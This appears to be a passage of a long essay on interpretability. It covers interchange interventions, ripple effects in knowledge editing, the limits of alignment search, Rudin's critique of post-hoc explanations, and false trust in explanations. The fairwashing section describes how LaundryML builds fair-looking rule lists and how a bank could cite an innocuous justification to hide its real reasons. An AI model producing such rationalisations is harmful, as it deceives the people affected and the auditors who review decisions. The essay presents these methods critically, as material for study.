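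The effect is probably limited, because the procedure tunes only one number per concept and can't pick units individually. Their sensitivity fixes the order in which they enter. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used separate pictures for the final test. In 2023, they counted the units whose sensitivity exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.9, without tuning, and found 16 for EmptyTrain, 18 for passenger cars, 21 for reinforced cars and 9 for war trains. Tuning in 2025 selected similar numbers, 14, 21, 18 and 11 respectively. The units may differ, but tuning doesn't seem to have changed how many were selected by much.

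Fixing the threshold before looking at any outputs would remove the circularity. One could also tune the threshold to a false axiom, such as that a reinforced car and a freight wagon make a war train. If the outputs then agreed with the false axiom almost as well, agreement with the true one would be weak evidence.

This objection applies less to the test with EmptyTrain and passenger cars, because de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tuned the thresholds on outputs rather than on the other mapping network's readings. The 2% also shows that the method can produce a result that contradicts the ontology.

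They did report some useful controls, including pictures on which nothing should change. They also compared several scores and several injected values, and varied the number of units. Changing too few units left the output as it was, and changing too many made the results worse. They didn't inject values into the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers, which would show how often an arbitrary change has the expected effect. They also didn't test whether injecting one concept disturbs others that the ontology leaves unaffected, for example whether adding a passenger car changes the reading for reinforced cars.

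### Do a fact's consequences change in a language model?

Researchers who edit facts in language models face a similar question. After an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a consistent model should also place it in Italy. Cohen and colleagues made this into a systematic test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). They call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects, and their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

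- **Logical generalisation:** facts that follow from the logic of the relation should change. If an edit makes Ann a sibling of Ben, Ben must become a sibling of Ann.
- **Compositionality (two criteria):** facts that follow from the edit together with another fact should change, as with the tower and Italy.
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit should hold when the prompt uses another name for the same thing.
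- **Preservation:** other facts of the same kind should survive, so Ben keeps his other siblings.
- **Relation specificity:** unrelated facts about the subject should stay the same, such as the tower's height.

Like the test sets for the trains, the benchmark covers both what should change and what should not. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that edit a model's weights averaged below 50% on it, even when they successfully changed the target fact. These methods include ROME, which Meng and colleagues had used to change where a model located the Eiffel Tower. The methods did especially badly on logical generalisation and compositionality. Larger models did better, while edits to well-known subjects such as Paris were more likely to cause logical errors.

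*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA scored 0.33 on logical generalisation and Dream scored 0.50, counting only facts that were changed successfully under both of the editing conditions the paper compared. These scores are based on nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, which are too few to compare the models. The results suggest that the problem persists in a different kind of language model, though neither model is among today's leading systems.

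The survey illustrates ripple effects with two sentences that state the same fact, "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris". Updating the model's answer to one does not necessarily update its answer to the other, so a researcher has to test each direction separately, as with the empty trains.

An edit can also change a related fact for reasons that have nothing to do with logic. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz et al., 2026) uses "ripple effects" for the unintended changes an edit causes, and traces some of them to entanglement, where the model represents two facts in similar ways, so that editing one disturbs the other. If moving the tower to Rome also changes the country in which the model places it, the model may have inferred the country from the city, or the two facts may just share activations. A similar overlap may explain why the reading for passenger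 cars changed.

*ChainEdit* (2025) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) try to make edits spread correctly. *ChainEdit* uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. This may well make a model more consistent, but when the rules come from outside the model, that consistency is not evidence that the model followed them before the edit.

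## Can an experiment decide between two theories of the same network?

Theories 1 and 2 of type B give the same output for every picture and the same predictions about switching P, L or F inside the network. They differ only in their intermediate concepts, which are X (long and freight) in theory 1, and Y (passenger or long) and Z (passenger or freight) in theory 2. An experiment has to change one of these three concepts to decide between the theories.

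Causal abstraction is a framework for designing and scoring such experiments. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a three-step method based on it. A researcher first writes the theory as a causal model, then looks for parts of the network that might correspond to the model's variables, and finally checks whether changing those parts has the effects the model predicts.

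### From axioms to a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. Theory 1 becomes a causal model with two mechanisms:

- X ← L ⊓ F
- TypeB ← P ⊔ X

The arrow means the model computes the value on the left from the values on the right. The axiom X ≡ L ⊓ F does not specify this direction. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and recomputes the later variables.

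Geiger and colleagues illustrate the experiment, called an interchange intervention, with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The theory is that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. The part of the network that supposedly holds x + y is called the site. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at the site. The researcher then runs it on another input, the base (1, 2, 3), with the recorded activations replacing the usual ones at the site. The network normally outputs 6 for the base, but if the theory is right, the site now holds 4 + 5 = 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

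An output of 12 would also fit a second theory, in which the site holds y + z and the network adds x afterwards, because 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the first theory still predicts 12, but the second predicts 13. Whether the experiment can distinguish the theories therefore depends on the choice of inputs.

An interchange intervention takes all the replacement values at a site from one real input, so they have occurred together before. This is an advantage over concept injection, which sets each unit to its own median, because those medians may never occur together. The values from an interchange intervention may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the activations from the base input.

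### Scoring a theory

Let N(b, S ← s) be the network's output for base b after a researcher replaces the activations at site S with those from source s. Let T(b, X ← s) be the theory's output for b after X takes the value it has for s. The interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, over a set D of pairs is

IIA = (number of pairs (b, s) in D with N(b, S ← s) = T(b, X ← s)) / (number of pairs in D).

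If the two outputs agree for every possible pair, the IIA is 1, and the site affects the output exactly as X does in the theory. Even the adding network has a million pairs if each number is a digit from 0 to 9, so researchers usually test a sample. An IIA below 1 measures how closely the theory approximates the network.

The method can give a negative result. Geiger and colleagues trained two language networks to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one contradicts the other. Their theory was a tree in which the relations between matching words determine the relations between phrases, which in turn determine the answer. One network, based on the language model BERT, answered about 88% of new examples correctly, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the tree. The interventions found no such structure in the other network, an older design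 called an LSTM, which answered only 46% correctly.

### The swap that separates the two theories

For type B, take a short freight train as the base, with P = 0, L = 0 and F = 1. Take a short passenger train as the source, with P = 1, L = 0 and F = 0. The calculations are as follows:

| | Theory 1, replacing X | Theory 2, replacing Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base alone | X = 0 ⊓ 1 = 0; TypeB = 0 ⊔ 0 = 0 | Y = 0 ⊔ 0 = 0; Z = 0 ⊔ 1 = 1; TypeB = 0 ⊓ 1 = 0 |
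| Source alone | X = 0 ⊓ 0 = 0; TypeB = 1 ⊔ 0 = 1 | Y = 1 ⊔ 0 = 1; Z = 1 ⊔ 0 = 1; TypeB = 1 ⊓ 1 = 1 |
| Base with the source's value | X = 0; TypeB = 0 ⊔ 0 = 0 | Y = 1; Z stays 1; TypeB = 1 ⊓ 1 = 1 |

The theories predict the same output for each train but different outputs for the swap. Taking X from the passenger train leaves the output unchanged, because neither train is a long freight train. Taking Y from it changes the output to "yes", because the base train already satisfies Z and lacks only Y.

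Suppose a researcher has found a site that might hold X or Y and makes this swap. If the output changes to "yes", the site does not hold X, and the result favours theory 2. If the output stays at "no", the site does not hold Y, but this only weakly supports theory 1, because a site with no effect on the output would give the same result. Stronger support for theory 1 would also require a pair for which only that theory predicts a change.

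Three pairs are enough to tell the most important possibilities apart:

1. The base is a short freight train and the source is a short passenger train, as above.
2. The base is a short train that is neither freight nor passenger, and the source is a long freight train.
3. The base is a short freight train, and the source is a long train that is neither freight nor passenger.

The base's own output is 0 each time. After the swap, the output depends on what the site holds:

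| The site holds | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (long and freight) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y (passenger or long) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The final answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a different pattern. Pair 1 alone would not distinguish Y from P, and pair 2 alone would not distinguish X from the final answer. Testing Z requires a fourth pair, because taking Z from these three sources never changes the output.

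A failed swap refutes only the claim that the tested site holds the tested concept. To reject theory 1, a researcher has to search the network and find no site that behaves like X. Finding such a site doesn't refute theory 2 outright either, because a network could compute type B both ways and combine the results.

### Why a high average can mislead

The eight combinations of P, L and F make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. Theory 1 predicts that replacing X changes the output for only 12 of them, so a site with no effect on the output matches theory 1 on the other 52 and gets an IIA of 81%. A site that holds Y matches theory 1's predictions for X on 44 pairs, or 69%, so it scores worse as a candidate for X than a site that has no effect.

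The remedy is to report one score for pairs where the output should change and another for pairs where it should stay the same, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did for concept injection. The useless site then scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

Another difficulty is that a site may consist of several units. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network with weights set by hand, where one variable of the theory records whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are equal. One unit outputs x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both units output 0 exactly when the inputs are equal, but either one alone can also output 0 when they differ, so it is reasonable to treat the two units as one variable.

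In the train example, the same freedom can make theory 1 fit a network that never computes X. Suppose the network with the lookup table holds L and F in separate units and doesn't combine them until its last step. If a researcher replaces both at once with their values from the source, the output is "yes" when the base is a passenger train or the source is both long and freight. Theory 1 predicts the same output when X is replaced, so the IIA is 1 on all 64 pairs.

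This match is defensible, because the two units affect the output only through whether both are on. But the justification for the train i₁ includes LongFreightTrain as a step before the output, and in this network that step exists only in how the researcher interprets the pair. Requiring X to occupy a single unit would exclude the match, but it would also exclude networks that spread the concept over many units.

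### Several theories can pass

Méloux and colleagues applied the interchange test to their small XOR network. They took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of units that could hold each formula's intermediate results. They found 159 ways of matching a formula to the network with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula. So the test did not show which formula the network used or where the network computed it.

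Wider hidden layers again made the problem worse, raising the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match.

XOR is an unusually weak test because two bits have only four combinations, which give 16 pairs of base and source, ignoring the noise that Méloux and colleagues added to the inputs. Type B offers more ways for a theory to fail, but the trains networks also have far more units in which to find a match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter use of causal abstraction would help. The interchange test ignores units outside the chosen sites, whereas the full theory of causal abstraction requires a researcher to account for them or give a causal reason for leaving them out.

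A theory can also be accurate but explain little. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that, under its definition, any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

### When the alignment is too flexible

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for concepts that span many units. It learns an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher assigns some of these numbers to X, replaces them with the corresponding numbers from the source, and converts the list back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs after these swaps match the theory's. In the original version, the map is a rotation, so each new number is a weighted sum of activations.

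Because the theory supplies the targets for this training, a flexible enough map might create the match that it was supposed to discover. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
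2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions show why the proof works. A layer's activations uniquely identify the input, so a map can compute from them what the theory predicts for a swap. Some pattern of activations also produces the predicted output, so the map can send the result of the swap to that pattern. The map then carries out the theory's steps, much as a powerful probe can construct a concept that the network lacks.

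Geiger and colleagues give an example in which choosing different variables changes the apparent algorithm. A circuit takes four bits. It computes B₁, whether the first two are equal, and B₂, whether the last two are equal, and outputs whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. A second circuit computes D₁, which equals B₁, and D₂, which is the final answer, and then copies D₂ to the output. Flipping B₁ changes the first circuit's output, but flipping D₁ doesn't change the second's.

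Yet one can translate either circuit into the other without losing information, since B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. Flipping D₁ while holding D₂ fixed flips both B₁ and B₂. The experiment supports a different circuit depending on whether the researcher treats B₂ or D₂ as a variable. If 1 and −1 stand for the two values of each bit, then B₂ = D₁ × D₂. A rotation can only add weighted values, so it can't compute this product, but a more flexible map can.

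Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested whether training could find such maps. Their first task had the same structure as this circuit, with lists of numbers in place of bits. Using the most flexible maps, they reached an IIA of over 80% on a network whose weights were still random.

In a second task, language models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the answer is Juana. The theory's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the theory matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It could also be aligned to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. An experiment that assigns the same algorithm to a trained network and to random weights provides no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

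### Restricted maps and new kinds of input

Researchers could allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, but they might then reject a correct theory, because some networks appear to store information in ways that no linear map can reach. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, rotations and similar linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and their score roughly followed the model's improvement at the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust linear maps for this reason, but said they could not justify that intuition formally.

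*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) addresses a narrower question about such maps. It starts from an abstraction already known to hold and characterises the changes of representation that are guaranteed to preserve it. Its results can therefore show that a known match survives a change of map, but they don't establish the match itself.

Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, though its strength depends on how much they differ from the training inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues scored the maps on pairs that they had not used in training, and the flexible maps still did well. But when they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read their order.

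For the trains, this suggests fitting the map on freight trains that are long because of two long wagons, and testing it on freight trains that are long because of three short wagons. If the map picks out the network's own concept of a long freight train, it should work for both. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that we should decide which mappings to accept in the context of generalisation and prediction.

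### A simple map can still mislead

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, that even a swap along a single direction in the space of activations may change the output as if it had changed a concept, while actually activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose one unit in the type B network, u, is 1 for long trains and −1 for others, but has no effect on the output. Another unit, v, is 0 for every ordinary picture, but would change the output to "yes" if it were 1. A researcher examines the direction halfway between u and v.

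- For a short base train, (u, v) = (−1, 0).
- For a long source train, (u, v) = (1, 0).
- Along the diagonal, the source is √2 further than the base. Moving the base by that distance adds 1 to each unit.
- The result is (u, v) = (0, 1), and the output changes to "yes".

The unit u supplies the information about length, v supplies the effect on the output, and nothing in the network connects them, but the researcher would conclude that this direction carries LongTrain and affects the output. Testing the two units separately would expose the problem in this case, because replacing u alone has no effect, and neither does replacing v alone, since v is 0 for both trains. Makelov and colleagues discuss what further evidence one would need to show that a direction is faithful, and they don't conclude that such swaps are useless for interpretation.

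Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a part of the activations that normally has no effect is not wrong in itself. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in that reply was that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. This is a good reply if control is the aim, but it does not establish whether the type B network's computation ordinarily goes through X.

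*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error that doesn't require a dormant pathway. In its hypothetical example, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. A direction halfway between this unit and the one that controls the verb can link the two. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man may then change "is" to "are", as if the model used plural verbs for women.

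Unlike v in the previous example, the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary use, so a check for unusual activations is less likely to catch the error. The same paper reports that DAS found such features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching a theory's predictions under intervention is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient.

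If DAS can find support for a grammatical rule that the model doesn't follow, it might also find support for a false axiom about trains when it is used to test an ontology.

### Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can also check whether such an experiment gives the right answer by running it on a network whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (2023) presents a program that translates readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Because the code determines the weights, researchers can compare an interpretation of the network with the known algorithm. The paper acknowledges that such networks are less realistic than trained ones and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

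A less artificial option is to train a network towards a chosen algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this with interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs during training. The weights are adjusted until the resulting output matches the chosen causal model's prediction. *InterpBench* (2024) uses a variant of this technique to produce 85 transformers from Tracr's compiled ones, plus one for a simplified version of the task with Juana and Kristi.

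In the trains example, a researcher could train one network to compute type B through X, a second to compute it through Y and Z, and a third to use a lookup table. If the interchange test identified all three correctly, its result on the original network would be more credible. But the training method uses the same kind of swap as the test, so the trained networks may be unusually easy to interpret. Success on them would show that the test can work, and failure would be a strong reason not to use it.

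### Choosing which swaps to make

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of interventions. Each picture in their task shows three handwritten digits, one of which selects one of the other two. The label is "yes" if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training pictures, high digits are coloured close to red and low digits close to green, so a network can succeed by reading either shape or colour.

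Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these pictures made no errors on new ones. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited a single digit so that shape and colour no longer had to match, the networks departed from the shape rule in 26% of cases. They had learned to use colour, and testing them on more pictures of the original kind would never have revealed this.

The procedure starts with all the candidate theories that fit the ordinary pictures. It picks an intervention on which at least two of them disagree, performs it on the network, and discards the theories that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining theories agree on every permitted intervention. On average, it needed 13.6 interventions per picture for colour changes up to a set limit. In all 1,728 runs, whenever the true theory was among the candidates, the remaining theories correctly predicted the network's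 behaviour on every permitted intervention.

That condition was essential. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built networks in which the unit that supposedly decided where to look had no effect, because a separate part of the network made the decision. Every candidate theory assumed that the unit mattered, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. Of the runs that could have changed this unit, 97% ended with a false guarantee. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

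The same could happen with the two theories of type B. If a researcher only makes swaps on which the theories disagree, one will usually do better, even if the network uses a lookup table and both are wrong. Some of the swaps should therefore be random. In the trains networks, a researcher would also have to find the site for X first. This experiment avoided that difficulty by design, because its networks held each digit's interpretation in a single known unit.

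### A protocol for testing an ontology

The following protocol combines these results but is not itself a published method. It uses the type B network and the axiom X ≡ L ⊓ F as its example.

1. Write down rival theories with equal outputs. These should include theory 1, theory 2 and a lookup table with no intermediate concept.
2. Add decoy axioms that have the same form but are false, for example that long trains with a reinforced car are of type B. Search for matching sites as thoroughly for the decoys as for the real axioms. The decoys should use concepts that mapping networks can read from the activations, because otherwise they would fail too easily.
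3. Before making any test swaps, fix the layers to search, the size of a site, the kind of alignment map, the pairs of pictures, the predicted output for each pair and the score below which a theory fails. Keep the pictures for finding the sites separate from those for testing them.
4. Include kinds of train in the test that played no part in finding the sites, such as freight trains with three short wagons.
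5. Choose some pairs because the rivals disagree about them, and choose the rest at random.
6. Test each implication in both directions, since EmptyTrain and passenger cars gave opposite results depending on which concept was injected. State beforehand which direction the justification relies on. For i₁, that is from L and F to X, and from X to type B.
7. Repeat everything with equally many randomly chosen units in the same layers, with an untrained copy of the network, and with networks trained to follow each rival theory. The first two controls play the part that control tasks play for probes.
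8. Report the results separately for swaps that should change the output and swaps that should not, and for each kind of train.

The possible results support different conclusions:

| Result | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|
| Theory 1 passes; its rivals, the decoys and the random controls fail | The network computes type B through X, at least on the kinds of train in the test |
| Theory 1 and the decoys pass about equally well | The alignment map, not the network, produces the match |
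| Theory 1 passes on the untrained copy too | The match is not evidence of anything the network learned |
| Theories 1 and 2 both pass | The network computes both, or the test cannot separate them |
| All the theories fail | The network uses another method, or holds the concepts in a form that the map cannot reach |

The networks with known algorithms help interpret the last two rows. If the test separates theories 1 and 2 in those networks, but both theories pass in the original network, that network more probably computes type B in both ways. If the test also fails to find X in the network trained to compute X, its failure to find X in the original is no reason to reject theory 1.

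## When is a plausible justification enough?

Following such a protocol for every axiom would take far more work than producing the justifications, and some uses may not require it. In 2021, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared ontologies to coordinate systems and wrote that explanations in either system would be "meaningful and plausible, which is often enough", but they didn't specify what such explanations are enough for.

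Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, observe that current methods mostly explain how a system reaches its decisions and neglect why, and that explanations should suit what their users already know. An ontology helps by supplying familiar terms. A doctor can do little with a list of activations but can assess a reason that mentions symptoms and diseases. However, Confalonieri and Guizzardi also count causal and counterfactual explanations among the answers to "why". The axioms alone can't answer counterfactual questions about the network, such as whether the type B network would have labelled i₁ differently if the train had been short.

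### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects after-the-fact explanations of black box models used in decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret. She wants people to replace such models with interpretable ones, whose form lets a person follow the calculation.

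Her argument has three steps:

1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, one could use the explanation and discard the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which.
2. Even an explanation that agrees almost perfectly may use different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a rule that mentions race could reproduce many of the predictions without describing how the model makes them.
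3. Accurate interpretable models often exist, so people rarely have to accept this risk.

The second step applies most directly to the trains. If theory 1 matched the network perfectly, it could replace the network for labeling trains, but it still wouldn't show how the network had worked.

For the third step, Rudin compares COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors to predict new arrests, with a short list of rules that a program learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Rudin suspects that such cases are common, because when many different models are about equally accurate on the same data, at least one of them is probably simple. She proposes a rule against using a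 black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

One reply is that this evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts such as age, whereas a network for images starts from pixels. Rudin answers with networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. For the trains, one could instead train classifiers for PassengerTrain, LongTrain and FreightTrain on the pictures and apply theory 1 to their outputs. The derivation would then be the system's actual last step, although how it recognises a long train would remain opaque.

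De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also reply that changing or replacing the original model may not be feasible. A hospital may be unable to alter a device it has bought, and someone investigating past decisions has to study the network that made them. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can require considerable computation and expertise, and that some applications might need a black box, though she had not encountered such an application. These points show that people sometimes have to explain an existing network, but not that a plausible justification explains it adequately.

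### Checking outputs, contesting decisions and completing an ontology

A justification can be useful without describing the network if the question is about the train or the patient. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether type B is the right label for i₁. The two facts and two axioms settle this if the facts are correct, which the inspector can check by looking at the picture. They would settle it equally well if the network's final unit were stuck at "yes". If the same faulty network labelled a short freight train as type B, correct readings would yield no justification, which would alert the inspector. A missing justification doesn't prove the label wrong, however, because the reasoner sometimes finds none for a genuine type B train either.

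A plausible justification can also be enough for contesting a decision on its merits. Suppose a network advises against giving a patient a drug, and the justification is that she has kidney disease, together with the axiom that the drug is unsafe for people who have it. If she can show that she doesn't have the disease, or her doctor can show that the axiom is false for low doses, the hospital should reconsider, whatever caused the network's output. The hospital should disclose all the justifications at the start, because otherwise it could answer each successful objection with a new one. But if the patient suspects that her sex influenced the advice, a medically sound justification doesn't answer her complaint, because the network may have relied on her sex as well as the kidney disease.

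De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also hoped to use their method to find errors and missing axioms in ontologies. Suppose someone had forgotten to include long freight trains in type B. The reasoner would then fail to justify the label for i₁ and for many similar trains, and a person looking through these failures would notice what the trains had in common. The network only helps the person find the gap. Whether to add an axiom to fill it depends on facts about trains, not on how the network arrived at its labels.

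### Debugging, unfamiliar inputs and hidden reasons

An engineer who wants to repair the network needs to know what caused its mistake. Suppose the type B network wrongly labels a short freight train as type B, and the justification includes LongTrain. The engineer concludes that the network misjudges length and adds thousands of pictures of short trains to the training data. But the mapping network may have misread the activations, while the main network reacted to something in the background photograph. In that case, the new pictures might not fix the fault.

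Predictions about unfamiliar inputs also depend on the mechanism. Suppose new pictures show freight trains with three wagons, all much shorter than any in the training data. The axioms predict "type B" for all of these trains, because any train with three wagons counts as long. A network that estimates length from the distance between the first and last wheels may output "no", even though it agreed with the axioms on nearly every earlier picture.

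Rudin describes a medical case in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network was using the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and not the patient's condition. Such a network may become much less accurate when a hospital changes its equipment. Rudin thinks that an interpretable model, or even a separate explanation of the network, would have exposed the problem. An explanation that highlights the important parts of the image might well do so. But if a medical ontology has concepts only for symptoms and diseases, a justification drawn from it couldn't mention the machine, and the diagnosis might still be correct.

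This limits another use that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite had in mind, finding biases that a network has learned. Mapping networks can reveal a bias only if someone thought to include the relevant concept. Even then, a successful reading is only a reason to investigate further, as with LongTrain in the type C network.

### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

Rudin's example about race shows how a substitute explanation could make a model look biased when it may not be. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues deliberately produced the opposite error in *Fairwashing* (2019). They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and they call constructing a fairer-looking explanation "rationalisation".

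They imagined a company that has to explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. Their program, LaundryML, looks for a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. It works as follows:

1. Record the black box's output for everyone in the group.
2. Search for rule lists with a low value of (1 − β) · disagreement + β · unfairness + λK. Disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the black box give different outputs, K is the number of rules, and β and λ set the weights.
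3. Remove conditions from the lists already found and search again, until there are 50 lists for each choice of weights.
4. Keep the lists that are at most half as unfair as the black box, and choose the one with the highest fidelity.

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 17% of women, its unfairness is 0.13.

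The weight β can change which list is chosen. Suppose two lists have the same number of rules, but list 1 disagrees with the black box on 4% of people and has an unfairness of 0.13, while list 2 disagrees on 9% and has an unfairness of 0.05. With β = 0.1, list 1 scores 0.036 + 0.013 = 0.049 and list 2 scores 0.081 + 0.005 = 0.086, so list 1 is chosen. With β = 0.5, the scores are 0.085 and 0.070, so the fairer-looking list is chosen although it describes the black box less accurately.

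Aïvodji and colleagues tested the program on two black boxes. One used American census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The other predicted reoffending in Florida, with race as the sensitive attribute.

| Black box | Fidelity of the chosen rule list | Unfairness of the black box | Unfairness of the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
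| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The second rule list gives the wrong output for a quarter of the group, which an auditor with access to the black box would notice. Single decisions were easier to rationalise. The income model had rejected 2,634 women whose cases met a minimum level of unfairness. For each of them, the program found a rule list that gave her the same output as the model and had zero unfairness among similar people.

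In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) extended the work to four datasets and to other black boxes, including neural networks. Simple statistical models with less than half the unfairness of the black box agreed with it on more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of cases in the four datasets. Fidelity was similar for people outside the original group and for other black boxes. High fidelity on new cases therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is honest.

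Whoever chooses the background theory can similarly use it to hide a network's reasons. Suppose a bank's network refuses loans partly because of where applicants live. The bank writes an ontology with concepts for income, debt and employment, but none for neighbourhood. The relevance test selects only concepts from the ontology, so nobody trains a mapping network for neighbourhood. For an applicant with large debts, the reasoner then derives the refusal from an axiom about debt. If there are several justifications, the bank can show her the most innocuous one. Checking fidelity would not detect this, because a justification for a single output entails that output by definition.

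The analogy is limited because LaundryML searches for rules that match the black box's outputs and look fair, whereas de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite wrote their ontology to describe trains. LaundryML's rules needn't be true of the world, but an ontology's axioms have to be acceptable to people who know the subject, and anyone with the input can often check the facts. These constraints would stop the bank from inventing a debt, but not from citing a real debt that played no part in the refusal. The published fidelity figures don't measure how often this would work with mapping networks.

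In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues found that computing the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations is a better way to assess the risk. A comparable precaution for an ontology would be to ask several people to write theories independently and to report how much the resulting reasons differ.

### Do convincing explanations lead people to accept wrong outputs?

Accurate information can mislead people. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. They showed 83 participants its predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third also saw charts and similar past candidates. The third group followed the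 model in 89.3% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. No participant correctly identified what the model based its predictions on. Correll and colleagues had chosen the extra information to be unhelpful, so this was an extreme case.

Results for written arguments are more mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from a language model, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

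| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

One-sided arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 100 such judgements per group. They increased acceptance of correct answers by more, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest when participants saw no explanation. The clearer risk is that people may overestimate what they learn from such arguments. Participants rated 83.0% of them as helpful for understanding how the first model reached its answer, even though a different language model had written them afterwards. They rated only 56.5% of the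 first model's own reasoning texts as helpful.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied something closer to the trains method: concept bottleneck models, which first predict human concepts and then compute their output from those concepts. Experts who could only read the concepts followed the model 81% of the time, although it was right about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct the concepts initially agreed with it 66% of the time and were more accurate overall. The concepts do determine the output in these models, so people can rely too heavily even on an explanation that is faithful in this respect.

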